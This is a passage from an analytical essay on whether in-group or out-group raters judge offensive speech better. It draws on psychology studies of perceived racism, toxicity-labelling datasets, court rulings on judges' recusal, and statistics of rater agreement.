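This is good evidence that involvement distorts judgement. It is also a slight problem for Adam Smith's account, because these participants had nothing to gain and had only imagined being one of the people in the story, as Smith tells the spectator to do. Smith could answer that the spectator has to imagine being both people. But an out-group rater who reads a remark and thinks "I might have said that" has imagined being only the speaker, and will probably distort the case about as much as a rater who identifies only with the target.

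The experiment also removed the main advantage of being involved, since everyone read the same text. Outside the laboratory, victims have often seen things that others have not. To test whether this knowledge makes up for the distortion, researchers need a question that has a right answer and about which the groups may know different things.

### A history test with invented events

Black Americans tend to perceive more racism in the United States than white Americans do. Nelson (2010), in *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity*, notes that psychologists had mostly explained this difference by people's motives. On this view, Black people may protect their self-esteem by blaming setbacks on prejudice, and white people may protect their group's image by denying that prejudice exists. Nelson and colleagues Glenn Adams and Phia Salter thought knowledge might matter as well, because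 someone who knows many documented cases of past racism may recognise a present case more easily. They called this the Marley hypothesis, after Bob Marley.

To tell historical knowledge from a general suspicion of racism, the researchers mixed real historical events with plausible invented ones. Nelson's dissertation describes the method in detail. The participants were 230 white students at the University of Kansas and 79 Black students from Kansas and two historically Black universities, Howard and Xavier. They marked thirty statements true or false and rated how certain they were. One true statement was that the civil rights campaigner Medgar Evers was assassinated for his writings. One invented statement was that Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football.

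These were the results for the statements about racism. Nelson counted a student as accepting a statement only if the student was at least moderately certain that it was true.

| | Real events accepted | Invented events accepted | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 75% | 30% | 1.44 |
| White students | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |

(Nelson worked out d′ for each student and then averaged, so the figures are a little higher than the ones the percentages would give.)

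The Black students accepted far more of the real events than the white students did and no more of the invented ones, so they knew more, like the in-group raters in case A of the invented example. The gap was larger still for the quiz's true and invented statements about Black achievements, with an average d′ of 1.47 for Black students and 0.41 for white students, which shows that the Black students had not simply remembered the grievances.

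The students then rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought racism was the cause of fourteen present-day situations. Some concerned institutions, such as universities that had ended affirmative action. Others were single incidents, such as a restaurant server attending to all the white customers before the only person of colour. Black students' ratings averaged 5.31 for institutions and 5.86 for single incidents, while white students' ratings averaged 3.76 and 4.87.

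Nelson measured how strongly race was associated with perceived racism before and after adjusting for students' scores on the history test. The standardised coefficient for race fell from 0.53 to 0.43 for institutional racism and from 0.36 to 0.27 for single incidents, so knowledge accounted for about a fifth of the first gap and a quarter of the second. The true share may be larger, because a short quiz is a crude measure of historical knowledge. But other factors could still explain much of the gap, and Nelson found some support for motive. Among students with the same historical knowledge, Black students who took more pride in their racial identity saw more institutional racism, while white students who took more pride in theirs saw less.

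However, only the history test had correct answers. Nobody established why the server had ignored the last customer or why the universities had ended affirmative action. Nelson's results show that people who know more about past racism perceive more of it today, but not that they judge present cases more accurately.

Nelson also describes an earlier experiment that illustrates the difference. Some white participants, chosen at random, read about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and about the FBI's illegal intimidation of Black leaders. Others read about political scandals unrelated to race, or read nothing. Those who had read about the real abuses found a new alleged conspiracy against Black people more plausible than the others did. The reading would presumably have had this effect whether or not the new allegation was true.

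A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who learns that a kind of harm is more common than they thought should need less evidence to believe each new case. For a rater with a d′ of 2 who thinks missed harm and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is about 1.42 if 30% of comments are harmful and 1.0 if half are. An in-group rater may therefore have a lower threshold than outsiders without being partial, because they have a better idea of how common contempt for the group is. But researchers choose the comments in a labelling project, often from places where abuse is unusually common or rare, so what a rater has learned from life about how often people mean such remarks badly may be wrong for that collection.

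### Later tests of the Marley hypothesis

The published version of this research, Nelson, Adams and Salter's *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013), reports much the same pattern, except that its white students could not tell historical fact from fiction at all. According to the encyclopedia article *Marley hypothesis*, the study had 199 white and 74 Black participants. All the white students went to a university in the Midwest, and all the Black students went to historically Black universities. Nelson points out in the dissertation that many historically Black universities require every student to take a course in African American studies. The Black students might have done better because of what they had been taught, and white students who took the same courses might have done just as well.

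Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, dealt with this by testing 111 white and 43 Black students at one racially diverse university. The white students again knew less about past racism than the Black students did, and this helped to explain why they saw less racism in institutions.

In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018) ran two replications in another region, with 228 white and 192 Black students in total. Unlike in the original study, they found no significant difference in historical knowledge between the groups in either replication, so knowledge could not explain why the groups perceived different amounts of racism. The effect of race on perceived racism was also smaller than in the original study. In one replication, it was about a third of its original size for single incidents and half for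 institutions. In the other, it was about a quarter for single incidents and a third for institutions.

Strickhouser and colleagues had many more Black participants than either study that supported the hypothesis, so their result is hard to dismiss as an accident of small numbers. They suggest that the difference in knowledge may depend on the institution or region. The encyclopedia article adds that white Americans may know more about past racism where they have more contact with Black Americans. If that is the explanation, insiders sometimes know more, but how much more depends on what the outsiders around them have had a chance to learn.

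Outsiders also differ a lot among themselves. *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (Dolan, 2022) reports a study by Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick in which 463 white adults took a quiz that again included the fictional Paul Ferguson. Republicans tended to score worse than Democrats, and people who scored worse tended to see less racism in single incidents. Zell warns that this doesn't show that ignorance causes people to see less racism. *Historical Narratives and Political Behavior in the US* (Ramos-Toro and Voytas, 2024) reports a much larger survey, which asked 14,044 Americans about the causes of the Civil War, the achievements of the civil rights movement and the legacy of slavery. Ideology divided people's answers more than race did, especially among white respondents. A researcher who knows only a rater's race will therefore often misjudge what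 the rater believes about racial history.

If ignorance keeps outsiders from seeing racism, teaching them history should help, and in some experiments it has changed people's answers. Bonam and colleagues found that people who learned how US housing policy had treated Black Americans acknowledged more institutional racism than a control group did. *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products* reports an experiment with about 120 people. Those who saw Black history displays typical of majority-Black schools perceived the most racism in American society (an average rating of 4.13), followed by those who saw displays typical of majority-white schools (3.84) and those who saw no display (3.38).

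*Perceptions of racism in voter suppression* (Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with a less encouraging result. Some of the 243 participants received a short lesson about racism in the history of American voting policy. It worked best for Black and white people who cared little about their racial identity. White participants who identified strongly as white perceived less racism after the lesson. Ignorance can't explain this, since people who lack only information should not perceive less racism after receiving it. They may have felt that the lesson accused people like them, or just disliked being lectured. Either way, although they were outsiders to this harm, they did not behave like people with no stake in the question.

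### What raters bring to the task

Research on labelling also suggests that many outsiders are less detached than they seem. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist fifteen social media posts were. Five were anti-Black, including one whose author doesn't like Black doctors and calls this "just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The other five contained swearing but nothing about race.

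The raters then answered questions about their attitudes, including a set from the Modern Racism Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. Raters who scored higher on it tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57).

Raters' race mattered much less than their racist beliefs. On a scale of 1 to 5, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white raters scored them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. About 26% of the variation in offensiveness scores was associated with raters' racist beliefs, and about 1% with whether they were Black or white. A company worried about raters' partiality would learn far more from their attitudes than from their race.

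Raters who held more racist beliefs or were more conservative were also more likely to call the posts in African American English toxic. They were more lenient towards contempt for Black people but stricter about the way many Black people talk, so a general difference in how readily raters call posts toxic can't fully explain the result. They may not have understood the dialect, or they may have disliked the people who use it, and both are more likely in someone outside the group.

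The finding about anti-Black posts is partly circular, because the questionnaire and the ratings measured some of the same opinions. One post asked "Where is white history month?", and a person who denies that racial inequality exists will see nothing racist in that question. The association was also weaker, though still present, in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts in conditions closer to those of an ordinary labelling project. But the overlap between the questionnaire and the ratings is still evidence against the neutrality of outsiders, because it means that some of them had made up their minds before they saw the posts.

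Not all of these attitudes amount to partiality. Raters who believed hate speech does real harm gave the anti-Black posts higher ratings, and raters who thought people should be free to say offensive things gave them lower ones. Both are general views about speech that even Firth's ideal observer could hold.

Sap and colleagues also looked at PerspectiveAPI, a popular program that scores how toxic a text is. Its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of other raters. A program has no stake in its verdicts, but it can learn partiality from the people who labelled its training data.

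### Judges whom litigants asked to step aside

American courts have had to decide whether belonging to a group should disqualify a judge from a case about that group. In 1974 a Pennsylvania construction union, Local 542, and two contractors' associations faced a claim that they had discriminated against Black workers. The judge, Leon Higginbotham, was Black and would decide the case without a jury. The defendants asked him to withdraw. They pointed to a speech he had given at a lunch for Black historians, in which he criticised two recent Supreme Court decisions and said that "we" would have to look beyond the federal courts for progress on race. They said this showed an "emotional attachment" to the advancement of Black civil rights.

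Higginbotham (1974), in *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542, Int. U. of Op. Eng*, refused to step aside. Under the federal statute the defendants relied on, he had to accept the facts they alleged as true and decide whether those facts showed personal bias for or against a party. A judge's background and associations did not count. He contrasted his speech with a remark by an earlier judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, who had reportedly said that German-Americans' hearts were "reeking with disloyalty" and had presided over the espionage trial of several German-Americans. Landis's remark expressed a belief about the defendants that bore directly on their guilt, while Higginbotham's speech had not mentioned the union, the plaintiffs or employment discrimination.

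He also denied that a judge has to come to a subject without opinions. Before joining the Supreme Court, Felix Frankfurter had co-written a well-known attack on how federal courts handled labour disputes and helped draft a law to restrain those courts. As a justice, he wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on that law.

The following year, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell faced a class action brought by a woman it had turned down for a job as a lawyer. The firm's lawyers asked the judge, Constance Baker Motley, to withdraw because she was a woman and had practised law. Motley (1975) declined in *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*. In a passage that the American Bar Association (2005) quotes, she wrote that if a judge's background, sex or race were enough for removal, "no judge on this court could hear this case", since every judge on the court had a sex and had been a lawyer.

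Even Motley's supporters thought she needed defending on this point. *Identity Matters* (Brown-Nagin, 2017) opens with a remark that Senator Jacob Javits made in 1966, the year Motley became a judge. Javits said she had a "great humanitarian instinct", but added that he had never seen it disturb her judgement. In adding this, he assumed that sympathy is a danger to judgement. For Smith, however, a spectator who felt no sympathy could not judge at all.

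The best argument for disqualification came up in a third case. In 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker struck down Proposition 8, which had banned same-sex marriage in California. After retiring, he confirmed that he had been in a relationship with a man for about ten years. The ban's supporters then asked the court to set his judgment aside. They argued that Walker might want to marry his partner, in which case he had ruled on his own right to do so. They said they did not object to a gay judge as such.

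Unlike the defendants in the other two cases, the ban's supporters alleged that the judge had a definite personal interest. A second judge, James Ware, rejected this argument in 2011, reasoning that a judge is not disqualified by sharing a characteristic with many members of the public and being affected by a ruling in the same way as they are. An appeals court agreed the next year. The ban's supporters had also argued that same-sex marriage would weaken marriage for everyone. If so, a married heterosexual judge would have had a stake in the case as well.

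In these rulings, the courts held only that the identities and associations of Higginbotham, Motley and Walker were not enough to show bias. They did not find that the three judges were unbiased, or that judges who belong to the affected group are better at recognising discrimination. An unbiased judge may still lack expertise in recognising it.

Courts also have a reason for this rule that has little to do with accuracy. If litigants could remove judges because of their race or sex, they could keep objecting until they got a judge they liked. Courts also have ways of catching a partial judge that most labelling projects lack. A judge has to explain a decision in writing and a higher court can reverse it, whereas a rater usually just records a number. So even if courts are right to presume that judges are impartial, researchers would be unwise to presume the same about raters of any group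 when they could check.

### If everyone has a stake

Motley's reply works against any rule that disqualifies people for belonging to the affected group. Applied to raters, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that belonging to the group a remark is about gives a rater a stake, and that this stake is enough to disqualify the rater.
2. The stake must consist in how the verdict will affect the rater, or in the rater's loyalty to the group.
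3. The verdict also affects what people outside the group may say, and they may feel loyal to the people who say it.
4. So not belonging to the group disqualifies a rater too.
5. Everyone either belongs to the group or doesn't, so nobody is qualified to judge.

If we think that somebody must be qualified, we have to give up the supposition in step 1.

Step 4 follows only if the stake in step 3 is about as strong as the one in step 2, and for many outsiders it won't be. The argument is strongest for remarks about women, because most raters are women or men and both have something to gain or lose from the rules about how men may talk to women. It is much weaker when a Buddhist rates a Protestant's joke about Mormons, because the Buddhist may not care about either side. Sap and colleagues' results show that some outsiders are partial, but those outsiders were judging remarks about the most contested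 racial division in their own country. We can't infer from this that outsiders are equally partial about every group.

Courts also have a stronger need to keep somebody eligible to judge. A court has only a handful of judges for a case, and if it disqualified them all there would be no trial. A company that needs labels can choose among thousands of people, so it could reject everyone with a noticeable stake, insiders and outsiders alike, and still have plenty of raters.

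The symmetry argument is sound against a company that turns away Mormon raters because they have a stake but accepts everyone else without asking whether they have one. If a stake is a reason for exclusion, the company must check Protestants for one too, and it should expect some Mormons to have less of a stake than some Protestants. A lapsed Mormon who finds such jokes boring may care less about the verdict than a comedian who tells them for a living.

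A company that screened everyone in this way might end up with a panel of Buddhists. It would then have a different problem, because people seldom pay much attention to disputes they don't care about. The Buddhist raters probably haven't heard the joke before, and they don't know whether Mormons tell it about themselves or whether it comes from people who want Mormons out of the neighbourhood. They could learn this, and might do so with fewer distortions than either side would, but most of the people who could teach them are Mormons or people who make jokes about Mormons.

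## How raters inside and outside the targeted group differ

Two large projects in the United States had group members and outsiders label the same comments, and in neither were members consistently harsher on remarks about their group. Anyone who thinks that members' stake distorts their judgment would probably have expected them to see more harm than outsiders did.

### Google's three pools of raters

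Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, each of which could be very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) or not toxic (1). The instructions defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

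Goyal and colleagues called a disagreement large when two pools' average toxicity scores for a comment differed by at least one point. The African American and control pools disagreed this much on 12.4% of the comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments that received the same average score from both pools.

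Across the whole collection, though, the pools barely differed. The table shows the control pool's odds of giving a harsher rating divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool saw less harm.

| | Compared with African American pool | Compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.986 | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

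Every figure except 0.986 is statistically significant, but with so many ratings even tiny differences reach significance. An odds ratio of 0.957 lowers a 50% chance of a harsher rating to 49%. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools strongly disagreed about threats in only about 0.5% of the comments. African American raters were also slightly less likely than the control pool to see insults.

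Two pools of raters can have equal averages and still disagree completely about particular comments. One commenter said sarcastically that a man was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. Another commenter pointed out, with mock innocence, that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and no control rater did. Across the two comments, each pool gave five "toxic" ratings out of ten, so the odds ratio is 1.

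In these two cases the African American raters seem to have understood more. The first comment mocks a racist double standard, and the second hints that the killer's race explains the crime. But Goyal and colleagues picked their examples from the hundred comments with the largest differences, and some of the others don't show this as clearly. In one, the commenter claims that white South Africans would rather die than share power. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Because the comment generalises about white people, the African American raters were not its targets, and partiality could explain their leniency at least as well as knowledge could.

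Some of the disagreement must also be chance, because five raters are a small sample. Suppose half of all people would rate a comment toxic and half would rate it not toxic. Two panels of five drawn from that population would have average scores at least a point apart about 11% of the time. Most comments don't divide people so evenly, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the 12%. A second control pool would have shown how much it explains.

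The figures for identity mentions are also weaker evidence than they look. About two-thirds of the whole collection mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only a little above average. The 49% is probably low because two pools most often give exactly the same average when everyone says "not toxic", and comments on non-sensitive topics are the most likely to get that answer from any rater.

Among the comments on which the pools strongly disagreed, the control pool rated about 1.6 times as many toxic as the African American pool did, and about 1.2 times as many as the LGBTQ pool did.

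### Missed harm and amplified harm

In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts in *ModelCitizens*. Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into two kinds. Missed harm occurs when the in-group label is "toxic" and the out-group label is not, as with the remark about keeping "them" from coming here. Amplified harm occurs when only the out-group label is "toxic", as with the comment about kung fu movies.

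Amplified harm was more common than missed harm overall. Out-group raters gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and amplified harm also outnumbered missed harm in posts about Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, out-group raters gave lower ratings than in-group raters, and missed harm was more common. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

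With only three raters from each group, some of the 27.5% must be due to chance. If 70% of people would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn from the same population and deciding by majority vote would disagree 34% of the time. But chance alone would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm, so the imbalance between them is better evidence than the total that the groups really differ. The differences between their ratings were also statistically significant.

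These results count against excluding group members on the grounds that they are oversensitive, since replacing them with outsiders would produce more "toxic" labels for posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. A critic could say that these members are not sensitive enough, perhaps because they have grown used to insults. That may be true, but it is a different complaint and needs its own evidence. A critic who calls members oversensitive when they see more harm than outsiders, and numb when they see less, is assuming that the outsiders are right.

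The terms "missed harm" and "amplified harm" imply that insiders are right. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders overestimate harm to women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people because Americans have become more sensitive about these groups. This is plausible, but the raters' labels show only that outsiders' estimates were higher than insiders'.

Adding context didn't generally reduce disagreement between raters inside and outside the targeted group. Raters first saw 2,520 posts without context, then 4,302 versions in which a language model had placed a post in a conversation. With the conversation added, insiders and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. On average, disagreement rose, mainly because outsiders missed more of the harm that insiders saw. Outsiders may have found the surrounding conversation reassuring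 when insiders did not.

### Why the direction changes

The tendency was the opposite in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where both Sachdeva and colleagues and Giorgi and colleagues found that people tended to see more hate than others did in comments about their own group. The conflict is sharpest for Black raters, about whom three American projects have produced three different answers:

| | Material | Question | Black raters |
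|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter | Ten questions, on respect, violence and so on | Stricter when the target is Black |
| Goyal and colleagues | Comments from news sites | Is it likely to make people leave a discussion? | About as strict as the control pool |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Statements written by a language model | How harmful is it to the community? | Milder than out-group raters |

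The kind of posts being rated may explain much of this. An outsider who isn't sure what counts as an insult may treat any mention of a vulnerable group as a warning sign, and so judge harmless remarks too harshly. *ModelCitizens* used equal numbers of posts that earlier scores had classed as toxic and as harmless, which gave outsiders many chances to make this mistake. When a remark is plainly contemptuous, outsiders have less room to be harsher than insiders. In the study by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found openly anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did.

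If this explanation is right, insiders are better at telling harmful remarks from harmless ones, and whether they look strict or lenient depends on the mix of remarks they rate. But biased insiders could produce a similar pattern by being lenient about the kinds of remarks their friends make and strict about the kinds their opponents make.

The wording of the question could also matter. Suvarna and colleagues asked how harmful a comment was to a named community. An LGBTQ rater can answer from their own reaction, while a straight rater has to guess how other people would react. A considerate person who is guessing may choose a higher harm rating when unsure.

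Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, provide some evidence that groups differ less when raters estimate other people's views than when they give their own. They had 637 people from 30 demographic groups judge 1,000 AI-generated images. When the question was "How harmful do you find this?", a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When the question was how harmful other people would find the image, the probability fell to 0.53. The figure for women compared with men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. Scores were also higher on average when people answered for others.

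Asking about other people raised the scores and narrowed the gaps, as would be expected if less sensitive raters allowed for others being more sensitive than themselves. However, Rastogi and colleagues did not separate images about a rater's own group from the rest, and "others" is vaguer than a named community. Their results make it more likely that wording contributed to the amplified harm in *ModelCitizens*, but they can't show by how much.

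Recruitment differed too. The company that recruited raters for Goyal and colleagues tested candidates on up to 50 questions, explained their mistakes, required at least 75% correct answers and then chose the highest scorers. Raters who have passed such a test already share a standard, which may be one reason the pools' averages were so close. All the raters were between 18 and 35.

Suvarna and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and screened for fluent English and attentive work. Some of their in-groups were skewed, as 90% of the Jewish raters were men and 93% of the women who rated posts about women were Christian. Another sample of women might have judged those posts differently. Because the American projects differ in material, wording and recruitment, comparing them can't show which of these matters most.

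### Matching insiders' labels and being right

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard against which developers score a classifier. As part of their case, they trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts left out of training.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In-group | 75.2% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
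| Out-group | 72.3% |
| None | 64.3% |

They take this to suggest that in-group labels are a more reliable guide to toxicity. But the test counted the in-group labels as correct, so it measured how well a model imitated insiders. If a third panel called a post toxic whenever it contained the word "the", a model trained on that panel's labels would score almost perfectly against them, even though the panel knew nothing about toxicity.

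Even measured by agreement with in-group raters, the model trained on in-group labels beat the one trained on everyone's labels by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts out of 669. Out-group raters matched the in-group labels on 72.5% of all posts, so the model trained on out-group labels did about as well as those raters would have.

Goyal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they warn that a classifier trained only on the control pool's labels could produce a "false negative" when the African American or LGBTQ pool finds a comment more toxic, and a "false positive" when it finds a comment less toxic. Both terms imply that the control pool is wrong.

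Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels and tested each classifier on collections that none of the pools had labelled for the study. Each figure below is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and Civil Comments is a collection of news comments, used here with its original labels from ordinary crowd workers.

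| Labels used for training | Artificial sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's labels produced the best classifier on two of the tests and the worst on the third, and the African American pool's labels did the reverse. Belonging to a targeted group therefore doesn't seem to make people better judges of toxicity in general, though it may make them better judges of remarks about their own group. On the artificial sentences, the classifier trained on LGBTQ labels was better than the control classifier at ranking harmless uses of "queer" and "homosexual" below toxic sentences without those words. The classifier trained on African American labels was worse than the control at this for "queer" and "gay". LGBTQ raters probably knew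 more about the harmless uses of these words, while African American raters had no special reason to.

That is better evidence of knowledge than the experiment with *ModelCitizens*, because the answers came from a source other than the raters. It is still indirect, since a classifier can perform well or badly for reasons that have little to do with who labelled its training data.

Suvarna and colleagues also used outside tests. One of them, HateModerate, checks whether a classifier follows Facebook's content rules. The model trained on in-group labels scored 76.0 on this test, compared with 74.3 for the same model without that training. Any set of sensible labels might have helped as much, so the researchers would have to run the same test on the model trained on out-group labels to find out whether the in-group labels were responsible.

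Their dataset could also support a more direct test of the raters. The researchers had a language model write a hostile conversation and a harmless one around each post. Raters who understand such remarks should rate a post higher in the hostile conversation. If the difference were larger for in-group raters, they would be better at telling hostile uses from harmless ones. This test would not require treating either group's labels as correct.

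### Disability and dialect

A study of disability comes closer to showing that insiders are better judges. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate social media comments on a ten-point scale. The researchers had classed 175 of the 200 comments as ableist, or prejudiced against disabled people, and 25 as not ableist. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average ableism score of 7.15, and non-disabled raters gave them 6.19. The averages for the other comments were 2.23 from disabled raters and 2.25 from non-disabled raters. A general habit of scoring high would have raised both of the disabled raters' averages, so they seem to have distinguished the two kinds of comment better.

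Part of the circularity remains. Phutane and colleagues found ableist comments by searching for posts that disabled people had called out, and by taking examples from disabled people's accounts in earlier research. The criterion therefore came largely from insiders, although not the ones who did the rating. The 25 other comments were also easy to judge, because some had nothing to do with disability and in others people described their own conditions, such as a heart problem that kept someone from wearing a mask. Even a rater who took offence at every outsider's remark about disability would have had little reason to object to these. A harder test would include clumsy but harmless remarks.

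The raters' explanations are more convincing because other people can check them. One comment was that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. A disabled rater explained that many people who are legally blind still have some vision. A sighted person could look this up and see what was wrong with the comment.

Insiders can agree that a text is prejudiced but disagree about which parts are. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), most of the 110 participants thought the stories they read were ableist overall, but they often disagreed about which sentences were. Chance and colleagues object that comparisons between in-group and out-group raters hide such differences.

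*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) makes a related comparison for African American English, in which raters marked the emotions in posts. In-group raters found more emotion than outsiders did, except for disgust, which outsiders saw more often in posts with a lot of dialect. In-group raters also agreed with one another somewhat more, which can be a sign of knowledge. But the reference labels again came only from in-group raters, and the people who wrote the posts would have known best what they expressed.

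### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is much thinner. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared how disabled people in India and the United States rated 100 English comments, 85 of them ableist. On average, the Indian raters gave higher ableism scores both to the ableist comments (6.97 against 6.47) and to the others (2.43 against 1.12). Unlike the gap between disabled and non-disabled Americans, this difference looks more like a lower threshold for calling a comment ableist than a better ability to tell ableist comments from others.

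The Indian raters had disabilities but may have been unfamiliar with the online talk the comments came from, so they may have misjudged some of the comments. In their explanations, they paid particular attention to what the speaker had intended and often expressed a wish to educate the speaker. Phutane and Vashistha did not include non-disabled Indians, so their results can't show whether insiders and outsiders differ in India as they do in the United States.

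In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three local raters in each country marked whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of local languages, culture and social media. They say panels of three are too small to link disagreements to the raters' demographic characteristics, so readers can't tell from the labels whether women and men judged remarks about women differently.

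The project shows that local knowledge matters for this task. For 306 comments, most of the Nigerian raters agreed that the comment was about gender but reached no majority on its attitude. Some of these comments contained phrases such as "man must hustle", which can be a description or a demand on men. Classifiers also did much worse at judging attitudes when Koch and colleagues trained them on comments from two of the countries and tested them on the third. A woman from Ohio would be an in-group rater for a Nigerian comment about women, but a man from Lagos might well understand it better.

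## Whether belonging to the group is itself the qualification

Suppose a forum post blames "globalists" for a factory closing. A Jewish man who doesn't know that the word can be a code for Jews reads the post as a complaint about trade. A Jewish woman who has received abuse about "globalists" recognises the code. A historian who isn't Jewish can explain how the code works and why many people who use the word aren't referring to Jews. The woman might also miss the code if she is distracted at the end of a long shift.

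The man is a member of the group but has no relevant experience. The woman has that experience, though she isn't thinking about it at the end of her shift, and the historian has a critical understanding of the remark. Labelling projects usually select raters for membership, because they can ask about it in one line on a recruitment form. Recent studies provide fairly clear evidence against treating membership as enough. They provide weaker evidence about what should replace it, because they didn't check raters' answers against an independent criterion.

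### Members who disagree with one another

Chance and colleagues asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that some members of their own group have reclaimed. The study covered three slurs (an anti-gay slur, the n-word and the b-word), with 100 posts for each, and each rater worked on one slur. Raters said whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclamation it might be. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author didn't.

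The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, but alpha also works when raters skip some posts. A value of 0.80 counts as high. Averaged over all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

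If membership alone made people reliable judges of a question with a right answer, members would usually give the same answer. Suppose that half of the posts are derogatory and that each rater independently judges a share p of the posts correctly. Alpha is then (2p − 1)², so raters who were right 95% of the time would have an alpha of 0.81. The actual alphas for whether a post was derogatory ranged from 0.19 for the n-word to 0.33 for the b-word. Under the same assumptions, raters would have alphas in that range if they were right 72% to 79% of the time.

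On these assumptions, membership doesn't guarantee the right answer, but the raters could still have known a good deal. A majority vote of seven such raters would be right about 90% to 96% of the time. Low agreement also leaves open whether members know more than outsiders, because Chance and colleagues had no outsiders label the posts. Outsiders might have agreed less, or agreed perfectly because they all flagged every slur.

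Alpha can also be low when raters rarely disagree. If 95% of answers are "report it", chance would produce disagreement only 9.5% of the time, so raters who disagree 10% of the time have an alpha slightly below zero. This may explain the alpha of −0.06 for whether to report the n-word when an outsider had written it, if nearly all raters wanted such posts reported. In any case, raters were asked what they wanted done, and two people who understand a post equally well can want different things done about it.

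Some of the disagreement clearly came from differences in knowledge. One post used the b-word for women who "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought the post was nonsense. Other raters noticed that the anti-gay slur sometimes meant a cigarette, as it does in British and Australian slang. The raters who understood these posts had come across the album or the slang, which the others might not have, and people don't learn about either just by being women or gay.

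Group members also didn't always have the knowledge they were supposed to share. One of the seven raters who gave interviews, a trans person, saw the anti-gay slur as a word that gay men who are not trans had reclaimed. The rater felt like an outsider to the word, even though the study counted them as a member of the group. Another rater left some b-word posts unlabelled because the posts also contained insults to groups the rater didn't belong to.

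Chance and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other members of these groups. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on AI, and gave the raters no training. Shared education and work should have made the raters more likely to agree, but some had grown up outside the United States or spoke English as a second language, which probably made agreement less likely.

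Low agreement is a practical problem for anyone who treats a few members' labels as correct. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) used six gender-queer raters to decide which uses of reclaimed slurs were harmful, then tested five language models against their answers. Two raters judged each combination of sentence and slur. All four raters who answered an optional survey identified with the word "queer", but only one identified with a slur for transgender people that was also in the collection. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many members must call a use harmful before it counts as harmful. If their raters agreed no better than those of Chance and colleagues, a different pair would often have produced a different "correct" answer.

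### Who counts as a member

The problem affects polls as well as small panels. Pollsters have asked Native Americans several times about the Washington football team's old name, the Redskins, and got very different answers.

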